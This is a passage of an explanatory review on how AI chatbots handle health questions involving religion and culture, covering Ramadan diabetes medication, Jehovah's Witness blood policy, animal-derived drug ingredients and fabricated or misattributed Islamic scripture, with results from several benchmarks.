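# Generative AI and health questions about religion and culture: accuracy, stereotyping and religious misrepresentation

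## What a health question about religion or culture asks for

A chatbot is a program built on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in late June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The share was 29% among white adults, 39% among Hispanic adults and 56% among English-speaking Asian adults. A quarter of all adults surveyed use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a similar overall share, 32% over the past year. None of the eight reasons in the first survey concerned religion, so it doesn't measure how many health questions involve faith or custom.

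A woman with type 2 diabetes who takes a sulfonylurea, a common tablet for lowering blood sugar, might ask a chatbot shortly before Ramadan whether she can fast and how. During Ramadan, observant Muslims take no food, drink or oral medicine between dawn and sunset. A good reply has to be right about her risk and the dose and timing of her medicine, describe fairly what Islam teaches about illness and fasting, and leave room for her to decide. A culturally grounded health answer here means one that is medically sound and accurately accounts for the practice that matters to the person asking.

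### The medicine

Sulfonylureas make the pancreas release insulin even when blood glucose is already low, so someone who takes them and has not eaten since before dawn risks hypoglycaemia (blood sugar that is too low). *Risk Stratification in People with Diabetes for Fasting During Ramadan* cites an observational study of 378 people who fasted while taking these drugs. One in five had hypoglycaemic episodes, and the rate was highest among those taking glibenclamide, an older sulfonylurea.

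*Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes* (Orabi, Elsherif and colleagues, 2026) gives the adjustments that a panel of specialists from Arab countries agreed on. A patient who takes a sulfonylurea once a day moves it to iftar, the sunset meal, and takes less if her glucose is well controlled. A patient who takes it twice a day keeps the iftar dose and reduces the one at suhoor, the meal before dawn. Patients on glibenclamide should switch to a newer drug such as gliclazide. Anyone whose glucose drops below 70 mg/dL should break the fast at once, and so should anyone who feels unwell, whatever the meter shows. The woman does not mention which sulfonylurea she takes, how many doses she takes or how well her glucose is controlled. The rules depend mostly on these details, so a chatbot that does not ask for them can only give her the general scheme.

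Her risk from fasting is harder to state than her dose. Many clinicians use a points system from the International Diabetes Federation and the Diabetes and Ramadan alliance (IDF-DAR). *The 2026 Update of the IDF-DAR Risk Calculator for Fasting*, by Afandi, Suliman and colleagues, classes a total of 0 to 3 as low risk, 3.5 to 6 as moderate and anything above 6 as high. Wearing a continuous glucose monitor subtracts half a point, and having had no structured teaching about fasting adds one. Pregnancy with any form of diabetes adds 6.5, which is a high-risk score by itself.

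Orabi and colleagues object that experts set the tool's points and cut-offs by consensus rather than from patient outcomes. They cite a cohort in the United Arab Emirates in which the area under the curve was about 0.61. This measures how well a score separates people who come to harm from people who do not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In a Malaysian study it was about 0.78. The panel also holds that fasting does not raise illness or death among people with diabetes who practise basic self-management. The evidence for this is largely observational, and people who feel able to fast probably differ from those who do not. The panel's position also appears to conflict with a review of type 2 diabetes that found hypoglycaemia 2.6 to 7.5 times as likely in Ramadan as in the month before. Both findings may hold, because more episodes of low blood sugar need not mean more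 deaths, but telling the woman that fasting is simply safe, or simply dangerous, would go beyond what specialists agree on.

### The religious teaching

The Quran exempts the sick from fasting but doesn't specify which illnesses count, so jurists have had to work that out with doctors. One result is *Diabetes and Fasting* (2009), a resolution by the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of scholars of Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh). It sorts patients into four categories by risk. If the woman's diabetes is stable and well controlled on a drug that stimulates insulin, she falls into the third category and is not allowed to break the fast. If she takes the same drug and lives alone, she falls into the second and should not fast. If she fasts despite the harm, she commits a sin, though the fast is valid. The ruling can therefore depend on whether she lives alone, which few people would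 think to mention to a chatbot.

The guidance that Afandi and colleagues attach to their calculator gives patients at moderate risk latitude that the 2009 resolution does not give its own medium-risk group. Under the guidance, fasting is obligatory at low risk and the patient is exempt at high risk. At moderate risk fasting is only preferred, and the patient may be excused if health concerns arise after she consults her doctor. Religious misrepresentation is a false account of a religion's texts, rulings or range of views, including one that presents a single school's view as everyone's. A chatbot would commit it by giving either text as the position of Islam.

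Medical writing can contain the same mistake. *Ramadan fasting for patients with chronic respiratory diseases* lists inhaled and intranasal medicines, without qualification, among the things Muslims abstain from while fasting. But according to *RAMCOM*, a study of clinicians who advise Muslim patients, a religious and medical symposium on this subject could not agree on inhalers, nose drops or nose sprays. Muslims usually regard such differences of opinion among jurists (ikhtilaf) as a good thing, and the schools of law differ on other points too. A full answer would also cover what someone exempt from fasting can do instead, such as making up the fasts in winter, when the days are shorter, or making a charitable donation called fidyah.

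### Her own decision

The sources disagree about who decides whether a patient can fast. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy bases the religious ruling on trustworthy specialists' judgement of the risk. The Arab panel wants clinicians to guide and support patients, not to decide who is eligible to fast. Many patients have already decided for themselves.

For *I am my own doctor* (2022), Bouchareb, Chrifou and colleagues ran 15 focus groups in the Netherlands with 73 Muslims with diabetes, most of Moroccan descent. Fifty-three of the 73 fasted, including most of those whose doctors had advised against it. The researchers recruited whoever was willing, often at mosques and at classes on diabetes and Ramadan, so the proportions are weak evidence about Muslims in general. The study is better evidence of how much people with the same faith and the same disease can differ.

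A 69-year-old man whose doctor had warned him about his kidneys and eyes replied that he was his own doctor. An imam told another man that he was his own doctor and could try fasting, and he has fasted since. A 62-year-old woman had a relative ask a religious scholar in Saudi Arabia about her case. The scholar told her three times that she was disobeying God by fasting, and she ate for the last nine days of the month. A Sudanese woman got similar advice from an imam and fasted anyway. One woman who was also on hormone therapy for breast cancer kept the fast out of fear, because she was unsure whether her illness was serious enough to excuse her. Others had accepted the exemption as God's will. Many fasted until they reached a physical limit, stopped for a year or more, and then tried again, so even an accurate record of what someone did last Ramadan would not show what she wants to do this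 time.

Some of these decisions went badly. A 39-year-old woman fell ill an hour before sunset, but lay down and kept fasting until the meal. She told the group she had nearly died and regretted continuing. Her blood glucose was 72 mg/dL, just above the cut-off at which the Arab panel tells patients to stop. The panel also tells patients to stop when they feel unwell, which would have ended her fast. A chatbot that gave her only the cut-off would have given her a reason to continue.

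Another participant told her Dutch doctor that she would not fast, then fasted. People in her position may prefer to ask a chatbot. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 18% of US adults said they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. If the chatbot replies only "do not fast", someone like her starts the month of fasting without knowing how to adjust her tablets. A reply can avoid presenting dosing advice as permission by stating plainly that doctors would advise against fasting in her case, while still telling her what to do if she fasts, above all when to stop.

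### How a reply can be partly right

Suppose the chatbot explains the exemption correctly, leaves the choice to the woman, and tells her to take her usual two doses unchanged at suhoor and iftar. The religious guidance would be accurate, but the full dose before dawn could cause hypoglycaemia by the afternoon.

If the chatbot gave the right doses but added that Islam excuses everyone with diabetes from fasting, a pharmacist who checked the reply would approve it. Yet under the 2009 resolution, a stable patient on her drug is not excused. She would give up the fast because of a false claim, and fasting may matter a great deal to her. Some of the Dutch participants who did not fast spoke of guilt and shame.

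A chatbot can also state the doses and the rulings accurately and still fail her, either by announcing that she must not fast or by assuming that she will and never mentioning that she has a choice. Checking facts will not catch either fault. Evaluators need to score the medicine, the religion and the treatment of her decision separately, because a courteous and otherwise well-informed reply can earn a good overall mark even if it gives a dangerous dose.

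### Why fluent text can be false

The way a language model writes does not guarantee that all the parts of an answer will be right together. Models first learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text and, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains, nobody has labelled the statements in that text true or false. The model then builds a reply piece by piece, using what it has learned about what is likely to come next. Its sentences are well formed because spelling and grammar follow regular patterns, but a particular fact may follow no pattern. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that a false continuation can be more probable than the correct one when the correct fact is rare in the training text or when sources express it inconsistently. Both conditions plausibly apply to religious rulings about one class of diabetes tablet.

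Later training, in which people rate replies, makes models more truthful on several tests but can also reward answers for sounding plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the problem of hallucination to how researchers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and none by declining to answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would improve the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. This second scoring method is much closer to the stakes for a patient who is about to change her tablets.

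### Adapting to a person and presuming about one

Clinicians had to take account of patients' own values long before chatbots existed, and they call this skill cultural competence. *Culturally Competent Oncology Care for Muslim Patients* (Alkhabbaz, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to deliver care that meets patients' social, cultural and linguistic needs. This leaves open how clinicians find out what those needs are. A stricter definition is the ability to recognise and respond to a person's own values and practices without presuming them from group membership. Stereotyping is attributing a belief, behaviour or disease to a person because of their group, without evidence about that person.

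Patients' accounts of their clinicians give some idea of how this looks in practice. Aly and Dunsmore (2026), in *Cultural and religious influences on Arab American healthcare experiences*, interviewed 20 Arab Americans, a small and narrow sample in which all were Muslim, all had a degree and 15 were women. The participants valued clinicians who knew when Ramadan had started, closed the door for a patient who covers, and asked what she was comfortable with. They disliked "cookie cutter" treatment. They also described clinicians who had the relevant information and ignored it. One therapist learned that a client did not date for religious reasons and recommended a fuller life with regular sex. Another participant had to refuse a cervical smear repeatedly before anyone respected her answer.

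A chatbot can also go wrong by assuming something the patient never said. One woman in the study said that shyness, not religion, made her avoid gynaecological examinations, and that her religion was flexible. A chatbot that attributed her reluctance to Islam would have stereotyped her while sounding considerate. All the participants rejected the idea that their religion kept them from care, and several said its usual restrictions don't apply when health is at stake.

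One participant, however, praised her doctor, an Arab American Muslim like herself, for making assumptions that saved her from having to explain. But that doctor knew her, and she could correct a wrong assumption at the next visit. A chatbot often has only one message to work from. That message may contain a cultural cue, meaning any text that signals religion or culture, but a cue is a reason to ask a question and seldom enough to support a conclusion. In a 2017 study cited by Alkhabbaz and colleagues, 65% of American Muslims said religion was particularly important to them, and about a third did not. Alkhabbaz and colleagues also tell hospitals to expect many visitors for Muslim patients, yet the patient at the centre of their review, a Syrian refugee with breast cancer, sent her family downstairs so that she could talk to her oncologist alone, and asked the oncologist to keep the diagnosis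 confidential. They advise clinicians to "Ask, Don't Judge".

The woman on the sulfonylurea raised Ramadan herself, so a chatbot that discusses it is adapting to her. If a man with an Arabic name asks about the same tablet and gets a fasting timetable, the timetable is based on an assumption that he fasts. He may be Christian, or a Muslim who does not fast. The chatbot could ask in one sentence whether he plans to fast.

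### The vocabulary of testing

Researchers measure how often models make these mistakes with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the replies, which lets them compare models. Experts are slow and expensive, so many studies use an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. An agreement coefficient, such as kappa or alpha, measures how far two sets of ratings agree beyond chance. If two graders agree on 80% of replies and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

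Human experts need the same check. Afandi and colleagues report an earlier exercise in which 312 specialists used the previous IDF-DAR calculator to score 26 patient scenarios. Overall agreement was only moderate, accuracy ranged from 33% to 85%, and the specialists differed most over patients at moderate risk. The woman who asked about fasting could easily be at moderate risk, so a benchmark with an answer key from a single doctor might mark a sound reply to her as wrong.

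## Medical advice for patients who fast or avoid certain ingredients

Doctors usually time medicines around meals, and a religious fast moves the meals. A Ramadan fast can last up to 20 hours, depending on the season and latitude. How much this matters depends on the drug. Metformin, the usual first tablet for type 2 diabetes, seldom causes low blood sugar, so a patient on one daily dose takes the same amount at iftar, the sunset meal. Premixed insulin, which combines a faster and a slower insulin in one injection, needs much more care. *Diabetes and Ramadan* (Hassanein, Afandi and colleagues, 2022) recommends taking the usual morning dose at sunset and half the usual evening dose before dawn. Someone who injects 30 units at breakfast and 20 at dinner would then take 10 before dawn and 30 at sunset. A chatbot that only replaced "breakfast" with "suhoor", the pre-dawn meal, would have that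 person start the fast on three times the recommended dose.

Fasting can also affect people who take thyroxine for an underactive thyroid, because a change in mealtimes can alter how much of it they absorb. Hassanein and colleagues report a proposal to take it late at night, provided the patient eats nothing heavy after iftar. Other patients refuse a treatment because of what it contains, such as donated blood or pig gelatin. To help them, a chatbot has to know what is in the treatment and what could replace it.

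### One drug in the guideline

*Diabetes and Ramadan* is the journal version of the 2021 guideline from IDF-DAR, the partnership behind the risk calculator described earlier. Its 53 authors come from six continents, and the Mufti of Egypt represented religious opinion. They grade their recommendations from A (strong trials) to D (weak evidence or their own consensus). Much of the advice on individual drugs gets a C or D.

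A patient's type 2 diabetes may be well controlled on one modified-release tablet of gliclazide, a sulfonylurea, taken each day with breakfast. Like the Arab panel, the guideline recommends that he take a smaller dose at iftar, and it grades this advice C. If he takes the tablet at sunset, it starts to work when he starts to eat.

A chatbot could give the wrong but sensible-sounding answer that he should take his usual tablet at suhoor, because the label says to take it with breakfast and suhoor is the Ramadan breakfast. He would then have a full dose in his body at the start of the longest gap between meals, and by the afternoon his blood glucose could fall below the 70 mg/dL cut-off. He might be dizzy or confused, and so less able to judge whether he needs to eat. If the chatbot had also not told him when to break his fast, he might try to hold on until sunset, as one of the Dutch participants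 did with a reading of 72. *Management of Diabetes during Ramadan*, an earlier IDF-DAR chapter by Hassanein, Al-Arouj and colleagues, says that anyone with a reading between 70 and 90 mg/dL should test again within an hour.

Nobody can say precisely how likely this outcome is. In the studies collected in the earlier chapter, between 1.8% and 8.7% of patients on gliclazide had symptoms of low blood sugar during Ramadan in randomised trials, against 14.0% and 19.2% in two observational studies. None of these figures comes from a comparison of dawn and sunset tablets. *Safety Assessment of Glucose-Lowering Drugs and Importance of Structured Education during Ramadan* describes a study of men in Bangladesh, Pakistan and India who moved their gliclazide from morning to evening. None withdrew because of low blood sugar, but all of them switched, so the study can't show that they would have done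 worse on a morning tablet. A Moroccan trial of glibenclamide found no significant difference in low blood sugar between the usual dose and a reduced one. The guideline's advice is cautious and based more on how the drug works than on trials.

### The Ramadan medication study

*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* (Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues, 2026) checked chatbots' answers against the guideline. The researchers wrote 23 scenarios covering the common diabetes drugs, from metformin to several daily injections of insulin. Each scenario gave the patient's age, type of diabetes, drugs and doses, then asked one direct question about Ramadan in words that a patient or relative might use. The researchers put every scenario, in English and in Arabic, to the free versions of three chatbots: ChatGPT running GPT-5.3, Google's Gemini running a model listed as Flash 3.1,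 and Microsoft's Copilot in its Smart mode. They ran the full set on 1 March and 15 March 2026, in fresh sessions without signing in, and collected 276 answers.

Every answer received scores for accuracy (0 to 2), completeness (0 to 4) and safety (0 to 3). On accuracy, 213 answers (77%) were fully consistent with the guideline, 33 (12%) were partly consistent, and 30 (11%) got the lowest score because their advice was harmful or contradicted the guideline. Each row below covers 46 answers.

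| Chatbot | Language | Fully consistent | Partly consistent | Harmful or contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | English | 32 | 7 | 7 |
| ChatGPT | Arabic | 38 | 3 | 5 |
| Copilot | English | 38 | 6 | 2 |
| Copilot | Arabic | 37 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini | English | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini | Arabic | 32 | 6 | 8 |

Harmful or contradictory answers made up 8.0% of the English replies and 13.8% of the Arabic ones, a difference of eight answers. Alomair and colleagues found no significant effect of language on accuracy (p = 0.79, against a usual threshold of 0.05), but their statistical model compares the whole range of scores, and the share of fully consistent answers was almost the same in both languages. A rough test of the worst answers alone gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance could plausibly have produced the gap. The data are also consistent with Arabic being a good deal worse, and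 138 answers per language are too few to settle the question. Gemini gave two harmful or contradictory answers in English and eight in Arabic, while ChatGPT did slightly better in Arabic.

Answers to the same question, asked two weeks apart, often got different scores. Of the 138 pairs of answers, 45 had different accuracy scores. The other 67% matched, but because most answers got full marks, two unrelated sets of scores with the same spread would match about 62% of the time. The study's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that here penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.20 for accuracy and 0.29 for completeness. For safety it was only 0.02, although 83% of the scores matched, because nearly every answer got the top mark and the scores varied little. A person who gets good advice and asks again to check could well get different advice.

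### Harmful, contradictory or both

The lowest accuracy score covers two different faults, so the 11% figure is easy to misread. An answer can contradict this guideline and still match another respectable source. For patients who take a sulfonylurea twice a day alongside another diabetes drug, the British pharmacist Gilani (2022), in *How to manage diabetes during ramadan*, advises omitting the morning dose, whereas the guideline's general rule is only to reduce it. A chatbot that repeated Gilani's advice might lose marks, even though the advice would be very unlikely to endanger a patient's blood sugar.

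The safety scores suggest that something like this happened. About 91% of all answers got the top safety mark, so at most 26 fell short. Thirty answers had the lowest accuracy score, so at least four of those received full marks for safety. They may have contradicted the guideline harmlessly. But answers also earned safety credit for warnings and for advice to consult a clinician, and a few such sentences may have offset a bad dose. Kalra (2025), in *Diabetes management during Ramadan*, notes that people who fast are less likely to see a doctor beforehand and more likely to fast against medical advice. Advice to ask a doctor therefore offers them little protection, and they may take the dose given in the reply.

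The scoring had weaknesses. The evaluator knew which chatbot had written each answer, and although the researchers discussed doubtful cases, they report no measure of agreement between independent raters. A preference for one product would distort the comparison between chatbots more than the overall 77%. Some of the change between the two dates may also come from the scorer rather than the chatbots. The paper has small errors too. It gives the median completeness as 4 out of 5 on a scale that stops at 4, and it places the test just before Ramadan, although *Ramadan for Youth with Diabetes* (2026), from ISPAD, an international society for childhood diabetes, carries a Ramadan greeting dated 11 March.

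The mix of drugs is a bigger difficulty. Several of the drug classes in the scenarios need no dose change in Ramadan, so "carry on as usual" gets credit for them. The same reply could be dangerous for someone on insulin or a sulfonylurea. Alomair and colleagues do not report which drugs the harmful answers were about. If most were about insulin, the risk is much higher than 11% for people who inject it and much lower for people on metformin.

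The scenarios also included details that real patients often leave out, so the study cannot show whether a chatbot would ask for them. The answer key was also becoming outdated, as IDF's *14th DaR Conference presents updated Ramadan Guidelines and Risk Calculator* (2025) announced in December 2025 that revised guidelines were due in early 2026. A chatbot could therefore have lost marks for giving newer advice.

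Alomair and colleagues did not score what the chatbots said about religion, but religious errors can have medical consequences. The guideline stresses that neither pricking a finger to test blood glucose nor injecting insulin breaks the fast. A patient told the opposite by a chatbot might stop testing until sunset, even if the same reply gave an accurate dose. The study therefore measures only the medical part of a culturally grounded health answer, for the models available to free users in March 2026.

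### Blood products

Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination with more than nine million members, refuse transfusions of whole blood because of a biblical command to "abstain from blood". For decades they were also expected to refuse its four main components: red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma. On 18 September 2026 their Governing Body announced that each member may now decide, according to conscience, whether to accept any of the four from another person (*Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*). The announcement did not change the refusal of whole blood. It was the second revision of the blood policy in 2026, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Jehovah’s Witnesses allow blood-derived products* (2026).

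The old rule still appears throughout medical writing. *Mechanical Support Escalation to Bridge Anemic Jehovah's Witness to Cardiac Transplantation*, a clinical paper from October 2025, describes a doctrine that extends to all four components. A model trained before the announcement can have learned only the old rule, and will probably repeat it unless it searches the web. A Witness preparing for surgery might then read that her religion forbids red cells and turn down treatment she would otherwise have accepted.

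The opposite mistake is to tell her that Witnesses now take blood. In *The End of an Absolute* (Bioethics Today, 2026), Rafael Escandon and Ian Wolfe call the change big but easy to overstate, because each member now decides and may still refuse all four components. Her membership doesn't settle the question, so a chatbot would have to ask her which products she accepts. The answer also depends on whether the patient is an adult or a child. Escandon and Wolfe explain that American courts protect a competent adult's refusal but allow the state to step in for a child. In one California case, social workers obtained emergency orders for a girl at twelve and again at fifteen.

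The Ramadan study has no obvious counterpart for Jehovah's Witnesses. The closest is *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, which tested three models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on 44 invented cases about patient autonomy, some of them involving refusal of treatment. In its sample case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses all intervention, and the model must answer yes or no when asked whether the ambulance crew should take him to hospital. A model could do well on such cases without knowing what Witnesses teach. The yes-or-no format also suits the subject poorly because these dilemmas often call for value judgements, as *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* points out. Anyone who writes a test on blood products will have to date the answer key, because a reply that was correct in August 2026 was out of date by October.

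### Animal ingredients

Animal material can enter a medicine as the active ingredient or as part of the filler, coating or capsule. *Towards halal pharmaceutical* treats products with active ingredients from pigs as haram, or forbidden. Material from permitted animals is acceptable only if the slaughter followed Islamic rules. Gelatin, which manufacturers use in capsules and tablet coatings, is a particular problem because it can come from several animals. According to *A simple and cost-effective detection of capsule origin source using FTIR-ATR*, a Muslim may take it only if it has a traceable source other than pigs. The paper also lists replacements such as pectin from fruit peel and carrageenan from seaweed. Gelatin from cattle might be acceptable to a Muslim patient but not to a Hindu who avoids beef, and a strict vegetarian would want neither pig nor cattle gelatin.

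A chatbot usually can't tell from a drug's name whether a capsule contains pork, because two manufacturers can sell the same drug in different shells. A wrong answer can lead a patient to break a religious rule unknowingly or to stop taking a medicine they need. The chatbot should say that it doesn't know what the shell is made from, suggest that the patient give a pharmacist the manufacturer's name, and warn against stopping treatment in the meantime. It could add that a tablet or liquid version may exist, though the pharmacist would need to check that one too.

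*Artificial Intelligence in Religious Certification* describes software that compares ingredient lists with halal databases and flags entries such as E441, a code for gelatin. The software works from a manufacturer's list, which a patient typing a question seldom has. The review describes the software's purpose but doesn't measure how well it works on medicines.

*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a test from August 2026, put 58 questions on the related subject of vegetarian and vegan nutrition to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao. Five raters with clinical nutrition training scored the 290 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, a safeguard that the Ramadan study lacked. But the researchers asked each question only once, and only in English. The questions were also about diet, and a chatbot that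 advises vegans well on supplements might still be wrong about what a capsule is made of.

### Other fasts

Good advice for Ramadan can be useless for another fast. Yom Kippur, the Jewish Day of Atonement, lasts about 25 hours without a break, so there is no equivalent of moving a tablet to iftar. Many Orthodox Christians go without meat, eggs and dairy for weeks but eat every day, which raises more questions about nutrition than about when to take medicines. Comparable test results for Jewish, Hindu, Jain and Orthodox Christian fasts are not readily available, and the 77% from the Ramadan study cannot be assumed to apply to them.

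Some of these tests could be based on existing papers. The reference list of *RSSDI clinical practice recommendations for the management of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a 2017 Indian guideline, includes papers on managing diabetes during Hindu fasts, Jain fasts and Buddhist Lent. After checking how much the advice has changed since then, a researcher could use these papers to write an answer key, much as Alomair and colleagues did with the IDF-DAR guideline.

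### General tests of medical accuracy

Estimates of chatbots' general medical accuracy vary widely, partly because researchers ask very different questions. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports a BMJ Open study that tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025. Experts judged 49.6% of 250 answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. But the researchers had designed the questions to steer the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem.

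The chatbots did worst on nutrition and best on vaccines, which is discouraging for anyone with questions about a religious diet. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers, and a question like "How do I fast with diabetes?" is open-ended. The chatbots refused to answer only twice.

Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a gentler test. In a university competition, 34 staff and students submitted 212 health prompts with the answers they got from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 8B, all now superseded. Nine physicians judged 76.2% of the answers accurate. But one prize went to the answer most likely to cause harm, so some entrants may have been looking for mistakes.

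The closeness of that 76.2% to the 77% for Ramadan advice means little, because the two tests used different models and assessed different things. The physicians' judgments covered a wide range of conditions, while Alomair and colleagues compared drug advice with a single guideline. To find out whether a fast in the question makes chatbots less accurate, researchers would have to ask the same chatbots about the same drugs and doses with and without it. Each version would need its own answer key because the correct dose can differ.

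## Errors about scripture and religious rulings

A chatbot can give the right medication dose for Ramadan and still misquote the verse that excuses a sick person from fasting. The Quran tells someone who is ill to fast the same number of days at another time. A chatbot that quotes the exemption but omits this requirement alters the text, and the patient may think she doesn't have to make up the missed days. The Quran doesn't mention diabetes, so a chatbot that quotes a verse naming it has invented the verse.

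A chatbot can also quote a real text but misstate how reliable scholars consider it. Besides the Quran, Muslims rely on hadith, which are reports of what Muhammad said, did or silently approved. Scholars grade each report as authentic, good, weak or fabricated, and Sunni Muslims treat six collections as the most reliable. For example, a chatbot might encourage a frail man to fast by quoting a saying that fasting brings health and calling it authentic, when scholars grade it weak. He would then give the saying more weight than scholars do.

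Another error is attributing a ruling to the wrong school of Islamic law, or madhhab. The four main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. A Shafi'i patient who asks whether a treatment breaks her fast might get a Hanafi ruling labelled as Shafi'i. Christians can get similarly mislabelled answers. According to *Organ donation*, a report on seminars with religious groups in Barcelona, the Catholic Church explicitly supports donating organs. Protestant and Orthodox churches generally don't oppose it, but they have no unified position and often leave the decision to the believer. A chatbot that told an Orthodox family that their church endorses donation would be giving them the Catholic position.

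The remaining error is presenting one school's view as the whole religion's. "Islam permits organ donation" is close to the truth, because there is broad agreement that Islam doesn't forbid it. But the Barcelona report also states that Islam has no unified authority and that donation after death raises more concerns than donation by a living person. Fertility treatment and brain death are harder still. *Mapping out the Trajectory of Islamic Perspectives on Neuroethics* classes both as *nawazil*, new cases on which neither scripture nor earlier scholars left clear directives. Jurists have to reason from general principles, so a chatbot that quotes a single verse as if it settled a question about IVF almost certainly overstates what the verse covers.

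Rulings on new cases can also rely on outdated medicine. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) notes that most Islamic bioethics papers on brain death cite clinical criteria that doctors have since replaced. A model could summarise such a paper accurately and still mislead a patient's family.

### Invented and altered quotations

In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) asked six models 251 questions in Arabic about Islam and told them to cite verses and hadiths as evidence. Experts in Islamic studies then marked each quotation as correct or incorrect, checking the hadiths against the six collections. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and all date from mid-2025 or earlier.

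| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

Llama 3.1 got three of 564 hadiths right. It quoted more hadiths than Jais or Qwen3 did, so readers can't tell from the number of quotations in a reply whether they are genuine. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, did far better, as did the version of Gemma that retrieved passages from chosen sources before answering. Every model did worse on hadith than on the Quran. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the hadith collections being much larger and more varied than the Quran, which is a fairly short, standardised text.

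Most of the false quotations appear to have been inventions rather than near misses, although the marking was strict enough to count wrong vowel marks as mistakes. The researchers ran a competition on the same material, in which teams built systems to find quotations, judge them and replace the false ones with the correct text. For about two-thirds of the false quotations, the experts had found no genuine text to restore, so a patient who looked for the original would find nothing. A system that declared every false quotation beyond correction would therefore have scored 67.5%. The best system replaced or rejected false quotations correctly 68.2% of the time.

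Larger and newer models are better at this, at least when they only have to check a citation. *Visual Sanad* (October 2026) tested whether models could tell valid Quranic citations from invalid ones in 2,400 images. GPT-4o accepted 14.9% of the invalid citations and GPT-4.1 15.9%. GPT-5.5 accepted none, but the later GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 4.7%, so newer versions aren't always better. The models hardly ever declined to judge. MiniCPM-V 4.5, a smaller model, was confidently wrong on 74.5% of the images and never abstained. Writing a verse from memory is a different task, so GPT-5.5's result doesn't show that it would never produce a false citation.

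*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), a July evaluation of AI answers on the Quran, hadith and Islamic law, found missing evidence more often than outright fabrication. The answers often cited hadiths without a book or number, left scholars unnamed or stated disputed opinions too confidently. A patient can't check a saying credited only to "the Prophet", and an imam may have trouble tracing it too.

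### Real texts with the wrong credentials

The largest test of this error is part of *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), an exam of 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, with 2,013 on the Quran, 4,000 on hadith and 4,000 on jurisprudence (fiqh). The study tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026. Averaged over the three subjects, scores ranged from 39.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 scored 89.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86.0%. Guessing would give 25%. AI companies have released newer models since.

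About a thousand of the hadith questions ask which collection a saying comes from, and about a thousand more ask for a saying's reliability grade. The researchers removed the chain of narrators from each saying because the names could have revealed the collection. Gemini 3 Flash named the right collection 96.4% of the time but gave the right grade only 82.9% of the time. GPT-5 scored 87.6% and 76.1%. The researchers describe a different task, matching a saying to its chapter, as the hardest in the hadith section, but in their breakdown the leading models did worst on grading.

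Even those grading scores may overstate the models' ability, because Abdelaal and colleagues used lines of Arabic poetry, not forged hadiths, for the "fabricated" category. Telling a poem from a hadith is probably easier than spotting a forgery written to sound like the Prophet, such as a false saying that recommends a remedy.

*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in legal writing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 65% to 68% of its questions correctly overall, but the leading models scored 23% to 47% on questions about where a legal text came from. A chatbot of that generation could give a sound ruling and attribute it to a book that doesn't contain it. IslamicEval 2026's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* describes a second edition of the quotation contest, which treats the verse, the words of a hadith, its chain of narrators and its claimed source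 as separate items. This lets researchers distinguish an invented saying from a real one with a false reference.

Good prose can hide these faults. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) compared essays by GPT-4o, Ansari AI (a chatbot that looks up the Quran and hadith) and Fanar (a model from Qatar) on the same 50 titles, taken from blogs by Islamic scholars. An automated judge built on OpenAI's o3, which could look up verses and search the web, scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six criteria. GPT-4o averaged 3.90 overall but 3.38 for citations, compared with 3.93 for Islamic accuracy and 4.43 for keeping to its theme. Ansari AI scored 3.68 for accuracy and 3.32 for citations, and Fanar scored 2.76 and 1.82.

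In a second automated comparison of the three essays on each title, Ansari AI ranked as the most accurate for 42 of the 50 titles, although GPT-4o had the higher average for accuracy. The study therefore doesn't establish which of the two is more reliable. All three systems fell short on citations, but the test was in English, which probably put the Arabic-focused Fanar at a disadvantage.

### Rulings from the wrong school

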